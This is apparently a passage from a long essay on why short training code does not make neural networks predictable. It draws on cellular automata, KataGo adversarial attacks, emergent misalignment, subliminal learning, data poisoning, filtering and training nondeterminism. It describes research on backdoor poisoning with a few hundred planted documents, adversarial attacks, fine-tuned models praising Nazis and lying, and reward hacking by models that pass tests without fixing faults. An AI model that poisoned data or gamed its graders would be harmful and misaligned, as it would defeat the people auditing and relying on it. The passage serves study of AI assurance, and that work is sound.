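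The theorem shows that something short to describe can still be hard to predict for an observer who lacks only the few bytes of the seed. An inspector with the complete training procedure has the seed and can reproduce every random number the run used, so the theorem doesn't show that the inspector would be unable to predict the result.

### Three rules of the same length

In an experiment with cellular automata, the observer has complete information about the system. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, from 111 down to 000, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, one for each pattern. There are 256 possible rules, and each is named by the number its list forms in binary.

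Finzi and colleagues generated random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The dataset came to 100 million tokens. They compared three rules:

| Rule | Outputs for 111 to 000 | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 00001111 | the opposite of its left neighbour | low | low |
| 30 | 00011110 | 1 if either the left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the other two cells is, but not both | maximal | almost none |
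| 54 | 00110110 | flips if at least one neighbour is 1, otherwise stays | medium | high |

With rule 15, the models soon predicted the last row as well as possible. This rule has an easy shortcut. Each step moves the row one cell to the right and flips every cell, and 48 flips cancel out, so the last row is the first row moved 48 cells to the right (if the ends of the row are joined). With rule 30, training made no progress. With rule 54, the loss fell slowly and kept falling as the models got more computation.

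The programs for rules 15, 30 and 54 are all eight bits long. Changing two bits turns rule 15 into rule 30, and changing two others turns rule 30 into rule 54. A reader who knew only the length of the program couldn't tell which of the three results to expect.

The result is unpredictable only in a narrow sense, though. Any laptop can run rule 30 for 48 steps on 64 cells, a total of 3,072 cell updates, in a fraction of a second. The language models failed because they had to give the answer without working through the steps. When Finzi and colleagues cut the run to eight steps in another test, a model learned to predict rule 30's result as well as possible. Training didn't find a shortcut for 48 steps, but one may still exist.

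In the second half of the eight-step test, the model saw the final row and had to recover the starting one. It scored below the best possible on this task. Assessors often have to work in this reverse direction. They know which outputs would be harmful and need to find out whether any input leads to them. Being able to run the program forwards may not help them much.

The program for Rule 54 is eight bits and a loop, but the best model of its behaviour that an observer with limited computing power can build is much longer. Finzi and colleagues explain this with Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton in which recognisable objects form, move and collide. Someone with unlimited computing power could simulate the grid and would need only the rules. Everyone else has to learn the kinds of objects and how each one behaves, which takes more bits than the rules. Assuming one-way functions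 exist, Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. In experiments, it seems to grow far faster for some natural data.

### Game programs that learn without data

An eight-bit rule is much simpler than a neural network, but some networks are produced by programs that are almost as self-contained. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2018, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead and choose moves. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search's choices and its estimates are closer to the actual results. The updated network then plays more games.

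AlphaZero uses no human games, so the rules of the game, the algorithm and a seed determine its weights, provided the machines carry out the run identically each time. AlphaZero is therefore about the best possible case for the claim that a short training program makes a model simple. Finzi and colleagues treat it as a puzzle, because the classical measures imply that the network learned almost nothing, although its weights fill megabytes and it plays better than any human. They answer that, for anyone with limited computing power, having a description of the algorithm is not the same as having the result of running it for thousands of hours.

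DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's weights, so most of the evidence about such systems comes from KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate that training KataGo would take a single V100 graphics processor over 15,000 days, or about 41 years.

KataGo adds some human design to self-play. Its developer, David Wu, gave the network hand-designed inputs, such as a map of stones that the opponent could capture in a ladder, a common zigzag sequence. The network also learns to predict the opponent's next move and who will own each point on the board, among other things. Since December 2022, some training games have started from positions that people wrote by hand. These additions are small compared with the self-play. The main network that Wang and colleagues attacked was older than the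 hand-written positions they describe.

### The weakness in KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it completely. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary network solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. Its training took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

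The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary is not good at Go in general, and human amateurs beat it.

KataGo's strength depends on its search. Wang and colleagues measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, but the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against it at that setting. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's method from the game records and used it without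 a computer's help to win over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's extra features don't seem to be responsible for the weakness. Without any retraining, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs that follow AlphaZero's method. People have also beaten both with the ring attack. Wang and colleagues describe separate work in which an adversary beat a private replica of AlphaZero in 65 percent of games at 800 visits.

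KataGo's code had been public since 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used the program heavily, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Nobody appears to have published a derivation of the ring weakness from the training code, either. The code trains the network to imitate the search and predict the winner, and contains no line about how to judge a ring.

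The trained network has a weakness that a person can learn to exploit, and even a well-informed reader of the code might have concluded that it would not. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The reader could sensibly expect the real version to come close, because any weakness that is easy to find should come up in self-play, and training should then remove it.

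Even after the weakness was known, people could learn little about its cause from the code. KataGo's developer suggested that the cause might be its convolutional architecture, which processes the board in small neighbouring patches. The network might therefore judge a group by local features, which are misleading for large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program with a different architecture, a vision transformer, entirely on self-play games. This took 563 days of V100 GPU time. The original adversary won 2.5 percent of its games against the new program, and a retrained one won 78 percent. That leaves self-play as a likely cause, but Tseng and colleagues do not claim to have proved it.

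### Attempts to repair it

Wu first tried to repair KataGo by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 playing with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further. It used a slightly different ring and won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network playing with 4,096 visits.

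Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo, for which Wu had added more hand-written positions. They also tried a defence of their own, in which they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In every case, they could train a new adversary that won often:

| Network | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
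| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It makes this mistake even though the network has an input that marks moves illegal under this rule. Someone who saw that input in the code might reasonably assume that the network uses it well.

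The repairs reduced the ring attack's success rate against the December 2023 network from 65 percent to 27 percent when KataGo searched 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. No later paper appears to report a defence that has held against new adversaries. It was difficult to foresee, either from the rings or from the training code with the repair added, that training on one kind of ring would protect so poorly against another. To a human player, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to deal with.

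### The argument about the genome

Biologists have a similar dispute. In August 2010, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil estimated the complexity of the brain's design from the size of the human genome. Ganapati's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* reported his arithmetic. The genome's three billion base pairs hold six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes, which shrink to about 50 million after removing repetition and compressing the rest. About half of that is for the brain, which gives 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code. Kurzweil added that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it and supplied it with knowledge.

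The biologist P. Z. Myers objected in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome "is not the program; it's the data". In his view, the program is the organism's development, in which billions of cells interact with one another and their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would be about 12 bytes by Kurzweil's method. Biologists could not deduce from its structure that it helps control how cells multiply. They had to change one protein at a time and measure the effect on the others.

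Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He said his figure was evidence that the brain's design is less complex than people assume. Myers answered in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) that the information in a seed does not limit how complex a process can become if it keeps adding information. He wrote that nobody can learn how much information it takes to make the operating systems and games that run on an Intel processor by counting its transistors.

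Myers combines two objections here. Software comes from outside the processor, as experience comes from outside the genome, and such input adds bits to the description. The effects of RHEB, however, may follow entirely from its sequence, the laws of chemistry and the state of the cells around it. If so, they add no bits beyond those needed to describe the cells, but working them out still takes years of experiments or an enormous computation. Kurzweil's bound could still hold despite the second objection if he also counted the cell that reads the genome. But the bound would not make the brain easier to predict, and his reply suggests he did not think it would.

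Both objections apply to a language model, because its training data come from outside the code. AlphaZero has no such data, so only the second applies to it.

### Short programs that people can predict

None of this makes short programs unpredictable as a class. Rule 15 has a shortcut that anyone can check, and programmers have proved many useful programs correct without running them. Here is a simple way to sort a list of n items:

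```
for i = 2 to n:
    take item i
    slide it left past every larger item
```

Before each pass, the items to the left of item i are in order. The pass puts item i in its proper place among them, so the first i items are then in order. After the last pass, the whole list is in order. The program only moves items, so it can't lose any. This proof covers lists of every length, including those too long for anyone to sort.

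The proof works because "sorted" has an exact definition and we know a property that every pass preserves. KataGo's goal is also clear enough, which is never to lose a won game by misjudging a ring. But nobody has found a property that every gradient step preserves and that would guarantee this goal. Each step moves the network towards the search's choices in the positions that happened to come up.

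People can sometimes be confident about a program even when they can't predict its details. Quicksort, a fast sorting method, splits the list around items that it can pick at random. If it took noticeably longer with a pseudorandom generator than with real coin flips, timing it would be an efficient way to tell the two apart. No efficient test can do that for a good generator. Finzi and colleagues point out that quicksort must therefore run nearly as fast with a good generator as with coin flips, so a programmer can rely on its speed without being able to predict which items it will pick.

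Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which let the adversary end the game while it was ahead. They then added a fixed rule, outside the network, that forbids KataGo to pass until passing can no longer change the outcome, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. The rule is a small mechanism of the kind that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, and a reader can confirm that it blocks the trick whatever the weights are. The rule did not stop the ring attack, which Wang and colleagues found by training a new adversary against KataGo with the rule in place.

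## What the training data decide

KataGo generated nearly all of its training data by playing against itself. Most networks learn from material that people have collected, such as web pages, labelled photographs or conversations, and the same code produces a different model from each collection. In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy argued that the dataset is therefore a network's real source code.

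A compiler translates a programmer's source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. In Karpathy's comparison, the source code consists of the dataset, which defines the desired behaviour, and the architecture, which provides a rough skeleton. Training "compiles the dataset into the binary", which is the trained network. He observed that architectures and training systems were becoming standardised, so most of the remaining work was collecting, cleaning and labelling data. When a network fails on some rare kind of input, its developers add more labelled examples of that kind rather than writing code to fix it.

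If Karpathy is right, inspecting only the training code is little more than inspecting the compiler. That is worth doing, since a faulty compiler can damage every program that passes through it, but a sound compiler doesn't guarantee that those programs are sound. Inspecting the dataset instead would be hard. Karpathy warned that networks can fail silently by adopting biases in their data, and that people can't easily check millions of examples for these biases.

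### Where the comparison with a compiler fails

The definition of a programming language lays down what each program must do. A compiler can reorder instructions or remove unnecessary ones, but the binary has to give the results that the definition requires. If it doesn't, the compiler has a bug, and someone can point to the line it mistranslated. Programmers rely on this when they review source code and not the machine code. (There are gaps. The C language leaves the results of some operations undefined, and many security holes come from those.)

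A training dataset gives the right outputs for its own examples but leaves open what the network should do with any other input. Two networks can therefore fit the examples equally well and produce different outputs for a new input, without either one contradicting the dataset.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, accept that a model is programmed by its data, but they stress how indirect this programming is. They are interested in alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Most current alignment methods, such as training on well-chosen answers or on human ratings, change the data that the model learns from. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines what the network does in new situations. Nobody understands either step well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard tests can't give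 enough assurance, because two networks with the same score may compute their answers in different ways and behave differently elsewhere.

They also argue that a dataset may fail to produce the intended behaviour even if that behaviour fits the data best. Their argument uses the learning coefficient, the measure of a network's complexity that Urdshals and colleagues compared with compressibility. Suppose one solution is simple and slightly wrong, and another is complex and accurate. After n examples, a result from Bayesian statistics gives roughly

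log odds of the simple solution ≈ (difference in complexity) × log n − (difference in loss) × n

The second term grows faster, so the learner eventually favours the accurate solution, but it can favour the simple one until there are many training examples. If the complexities differ by 100 and the losses by 0.001 per example, it favours the simple solution up to about 1.4 million examples. The simple solution could be a shortcut that ignores rare cases. The formula describes an idealised learner, not gradient descent, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks approached the simpler solution first and the more complex one later.

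### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, meaning that they trained it further on a small new dataset. In each example, a user asked for help with a coding task, and the assistant replied with insecure code and did not warn the user. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied in answer to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

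*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets from that study. One kept the users' requests but replaced the answers with secure code. The other, the educational dataset, kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. The educational dataset differed from the original only in why users said they wanted the code, and this was enough to change the model's answers on unrelated subjects.

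Dubiński and colleagues then tested the educational dataset more thoroughly by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on it with seven seeds and asking each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. Almost none of the answers were misaligned, but when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the educational requests, 7.1 percent were. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings. GPT-4o showed no clear effect, at 0.3 percent, so the result may not hold for other models. But in GPT-4.1, the stated purpose seems to have confined the misalignment to certain contexts without removing it.

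Diluting the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of its fine-tuning examples were insecure code. When asked to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time with only 20 percent insecure code. For these models, reading the training data would have been a better test than asking the standard questions, which they would have passed. A reader would have noticed the insecure code within minutes, but probably would not have guessed that it could lead a model to praise Nazis.

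*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that such effects are partly predictable. Li and colleagues used 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, and 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they ran each model on the prompts and the training examples and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts whose activations had been closer to those of the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The prediction required a trained model, so someone with only the code and the dataset could not have made it. Li and colleagues scored harmfulness with another language model, whose scores correlated at about 0.6 with their own.

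They also changed the format of datasets while keeping the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into Python functions that return it. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 percent on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similar sensitivity to surface features. It found that response length largely explained why a small number of good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. A reviewer who reads the data for meaning could easily overlook length and format.

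Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried the opposite experiment, keeping one narrow dataset and changing the learning schedule. They found no strong runs that fitted the data equally well and had clearly better alignment scores. This is some evidence that the effect comes more from the data than from the settings, though they may have missed a schedule that works. The percentages in this research also need some caution, because a single misalignment rate depends on who or what judges the answers, where the judge sets the threshold and which questions researchers ask (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

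### Traits in data that look unrelated

A reviewer could at least recognise insecure code. In the same year, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a dataset can change a model's behaviour even if it contains nothing about that behaviour. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. An instruction tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
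2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats much more often after training, even though its training data contained only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found that a student picks up a teacher's trait from the teacher's numbers largely when both start from the same trained network, called the base model. They explained this with a theorem about shared starting weights. Roughly, fine-tuning a trait into the teacher changes its weights slightly, which slightly affects all its outputs, including numbers. Training the student to produce the same numbers moves its weights in a similar direction. Training a network with different starting weights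 on those numbers changes it in some other way.

Later experiments mostly support this condition, but it isn't absolute. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a Qwen model wrote a million number sequences under the cat instruction. A student with the same base model, trained on these sequences, named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same sequences with the same settings did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

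The most systematic test is *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). It used small models whose developers had trained them several times, varying the starting weights and the order of the data separately. For each pair of teacher and student models, it compared the students with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control did. Among those students, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the data order both differed, 19 percent beat every control, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much rarer and weaker without one.

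Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and disappears when all the weights are trained. It also depended on the wording around the questions. In one setting, 50.4 percent of a student's answers named wolves when the conversation began with the same standard instruction as in training, compared with 12.9 percent when there was no instruction. Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation, though their models were much smaller.

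Abilities can also pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on these answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions did not improve, nor did a student with a different base model.

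This is a serious problem for the idea of data as source code. A line of source code means the same thing whichever computer compiles it, but the effect of these number lists depends on the weights the student already has. Reading the lists would be pointless, and a reviewer would learn more from a record of which model wrote them.

### A few hundred documents among millions

A small part of a dataset can matter even when developers train a model from scratch on a huge corpus. An attacker who poisons a dataset plants documents in it to give the model a hidden behaviour that usually appears only after a certain trigger phrase. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), tested this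 assumption with 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The team planted 100, 250 or 500 documents and repeated each combination with three seeds. The hidden behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger, was harmless.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack. For the 13-billion-weight model, the planted documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The models produced normal text without the trigger, so an ordinary test would not have detected the attack.

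Such an attack may not survive later training. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the hidden behaviour. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied planted text that favours one answer over another, in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. The text had about the same effect on newly trained models of every size, but after training to follow instructions, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect and the largest kept under 15 percent. These models are small by current standards, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on models as large as the leading ones.

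### What people can check without reading everything

Reading the whole corpus is not feasible. Olmo 3's main training phase used 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 4.1 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. A person who reads 240 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 143,000 years to read them all. A thousand such readers would need 143 years, and they would have to remember what they had read well enough to notice patterns across documents.

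Random samples are a good way to learn what is common in a corpus. If a reviewer reads m randomly chosen documents and finds none of a certain kind, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that such documents make up less than about 3/m of the corpus, or one in a thousand when m is 3,000.

Sampling is nearly useless against poisoning. Suppose 260 billion tokens are split into 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 250 of those documents are poisoned. The reviewer would need to read about three million documents to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one poisoned document, which would take around 80 working years at the same reading speed, and would also have to recognise the poisoned document.

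Provenance records show each document's source, collection date and processing. Developers can also store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. These records let an auditor confirm that the reviewed corpus matches the one on file, exclude sources that outsiders can edit, and find out which model wrote any synthetic text. They don't show that a document is harmless. Most training text comes from the public web, where an attacker can publish poisoned text, and the provenance record for that text can still be accurate.

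Influence estimates start from something the model does and look for the training examples responsible. The exact method would be to remove one document, train again and compare the two models, but repeating that for millions of documents is impossible. An approximation uses the gradients from training. If the program takes one small step on document B, the loss on some other text A changes by about

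−learning rate × (gradient for A · gradient for B)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of slopes entry by entry and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, training on B made the model more likely to produce A. Adding these sums over the steps that used B gives a rough estimate of B's influence on A.

The calculation requires the model's weights, ideally from several points during training. Someone also has to choose A first, so the calculation is more useful for investigating a known fault than for ruling out unknown ones. Estimates for single documents can mislead if the documents have an effect only in large enough numbers. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 were enough and 100 were not. Some special training methods provably limit the influence of any one record, but ordinary training does not.

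### Removing a subject from the data

Filtering has produced the strongest evidence that work on the data can establish something about the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models without knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. One model got unfiltered data, and the others got data from which a program had removed documents about the subject.

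Their filter had two stages. The first kept every document with fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, about 92 percent of the total. The second used a small language model to select which of the remaining documents to keep. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged by the keyword list, or 8 to 9 percent of the total. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

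O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with harmless questions on related biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training. Even ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid those safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

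This supports the claim that a particular model can't easily supply certain facts because its training data didn't include them. But the filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage, so a model that can search the web could find the facts it lacks. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attack that used both such passages and fine-tuning. The tests consisted of multiple-choice questions about substitute topics, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might succeed.

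Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite work in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge and can arise without such documents. Emergent misalignment fits this explanation, since a filter for Nazi propaganda would not have removed any of the insecure code that caused it.

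O'Brien and colleagues knew that the filter had worked because they attacked and tested the finished models. Someone with only the filter's code and its list of removed documents could reasonably have expected this result, but would not have known how much the model had learned from documents the filter missed.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, and that the advantage of filtering grows with model size. Nobody has tested this method on models with more than about 7 billion weights. The paper warns that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. As of August 2025, several leading developers had said they filter their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained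 exactly what they removed or how they checked the result.

### When the model produces its own data

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning after the main training. The model attempts a task in an environment, a grader scores the attempt, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Written as a program, this is no longer than the loop for predicting text:

```
repeat many times:
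    task    = environment.next_task()
    attempt = run(model, environment, task)
    score   = grader(task, attempt)
    adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely
```

The environment and the grader are separate pieces of software that can be much larger than the training loop. For AlphaZero, they were tiny, consisting only of the rules of the game and a check of who won. When a language model is trained to repair software, the environment might be a working Linux computer with a copy of someone's project, and the grader might be the project's own tests. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code. A claim that the training program is a few thousand lines long leaves out the environment and the grader, even though a change to any part of them could change which attempts score highly.

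Some tasks, such as giving tactful advice, have no program that can score them. For these, developers often use another language model as the grader. That model has its own weights, training code and data, so an auditor trying to avoid examining the first trained network has to examine the grader instead.

Graders are also sometimes wrong. If a model can pass a project's tests without fixing the fault, training will reinforce that behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking. Li and colleagues list reinforcement learning with reward hacking among the kinds of training that have led to emergent misalignment. A badly written test can therefore change how the model behaves on other tasks.

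Reviewers can start reading an ordinary dataset before training begins. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning the model also shapes its own data, as AlphaZero did by playing games against itself. Reviewers can study the environments and graders in advance, but they can read the model's attempts only once the run produces them.

Even a complete log of the attempts could miss something important. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had the student write all of its own training text by continuing passages from an existing corpus. The teacher, which had a preference for a certain animal, only supplied probabilities for the next token at each point in the text, and the student learned to match them. The student still acquired the preference after Tang and colleagues removed texts that contained the animal's name or related words. Much of the effect came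 from the probabilities that the teacher gave to animal names, and a log of the text would not include those probabilities.

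## What random seeds, data order and hardware decide

Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different sets of weights, because training depends partly on chance. Some people who reject the claim that a short program makes a simple model argue that this randomness is the source of the complexity. They could mean that chance makes the weights longer to describe, or that it changes what the model does. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the number of random bits need not reflect how much they affect the model's behavior.

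### Where chance enters a training run

Most of the random choices come from the training code:

- The starting weights and the order of the examples are random.
- Data augmentation randomly alters the examples, for instance by flipping or cropping photographs, to add variety.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step, so that the network doesn't come to depend too heavily on any one part.
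- In reinforcement learning, the program picks the model's moves or words at random, using the probabilities that the model outputs.

A pseudorandom generator makes all these choices, so anyone who fixes the seed also fixes them. The hardware adds variation that no seed controls. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units and may add their partial results in whatever order they finish. On paper the order of addition makes no difference, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after every addition. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits. With the three numbers 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, the computer gets

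(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition, which computers use to train neural networks, is not associative, meaning that the way numbers are grouped can change the result. For example, 32-bit floating point can't store 100,000,001, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1.

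The differences in training are normally much smaller than in this example. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that the output of one operation in cuDNN, a library of basic operations for neural networks, varied by 0.003 percent. Programmers can switch this variation off, but this makes the operations about 15 percent slower. They can't seed it, so they can't choose one of the possible orders and repeat it later.

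Reinforcement learning can add other sources of variation between runs. If the model is learning to repair software, for example, a test might time out in one run and finish in another only because the machine was busier during the first.

### What chance adds in bits

The seeded choices add only the seed's 64 bits to the description of the weights, but hardware variation must be recorded case by case. Each time a sum could have rounded up or down, and the difference changed the weights, reproducing those exact weights takes one more bit to record which happened. If this occurred 1,000 times in each of 100,000 steps, the record would take 100 million bits, or 12.5 MB. That is far longer than nanoGPT's code but much shorter than its 496 MB weight file.

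Training runs don't normally keep such a log. Without one, the written procedure and the seed together don't determine the weights, unless the developers use one of the methods for exactly repeatable training. This undermines the second premise of the argument for checking only the procedure.

But these extra bits are about as informative as coin flips. They identify one run's weights among all those the procedure might have produced, and they contain no facts about language or photographs. Someone who needs an equally good model, but not that exact one, can ignore the log and train again. The reply is therefore mostly wrong as a claim about information. Chance can lengthen the description of the exact weights, but it doesn't supply what the model has learned. For assurance, it matters more whether the next model from the same procedure would behave like the last one.

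### How a one-bit difference grows

Summers and Dinneen trained a ResNet, a common type of convolutional image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs with every source of randomness fixed. It reached 90.0 percent accuracy. They then repeated the run, changing only the starting value of a single weight in the first layer. They moved it by the smallest step that a 32-bit number allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the gap had nearly closed, and the second network scored 90.12 percent.

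The two final networks had similar scores but were not the same. To measure such differences, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each source of chance, varying only that source, and counted how often two networks gave different labels to the same test image. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7 percent of the images when the starting weights varied, 10.6 percent when the shuffling varied, and 10.5 percent when only cuDNN's rounding varied. Changing one bit of one weight led to 10.6 percent disagreement. A small language model showed the same pattern, with 17.3 percent disagreement for new starting weights and 17.7 percent for the one-bit change.

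The differences grow because each gradient depends on the current weights. A tiny difference in the weights changes the next step slightly, which changes the weights a little more. If the loss has many valleys, the two runs can end up in different ones. A network with only one layer of weights, like the four-weight network that averages pixels, has a bowl-shaped loss. In a one-layer network, the one-bit change did not alter any test predictions, but adding a second layer brought the variation back.

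Training is most sensitive to small changes in the weights at the start. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for a while, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and then trained both on identical batches with no other randomness. They then blended the two networks' final weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. A rise in loss between the two networks means they ended in different valleys of the loss. Changing a single weight at the start reliably produced such a rise. The same small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5 percent of the way through training, and by the halfway point only very large changes had any effect.

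Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) ran an earlier version of this experiment in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. After splitting a network into two copies, they trained each with a different batch order and different augmentation. When they split the copies at the start of training, blending the final weights produced, for most networks, a network that did no better than guessing. A small network for CIFAR-10 became stable after 3 percent of training, meaning that blending copies split at that point raised the error by less than two points. A larger network for ImageNet became stable after 20 percent.

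However, Summers and Dinneen found that chance still matters after early training. When they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then let them differ, the final accuracies varied almost as much as if the runs had differed from the start. This result and Frankle and colleagues' can both be right, because the two experiments measure different things. Stability in Frankle and colleagues' sense means that the weights end up in the same region, but two networks can lie in the same valley and still label some images differently, as Kwok and colleagues point out.

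### Why average scores hardly change

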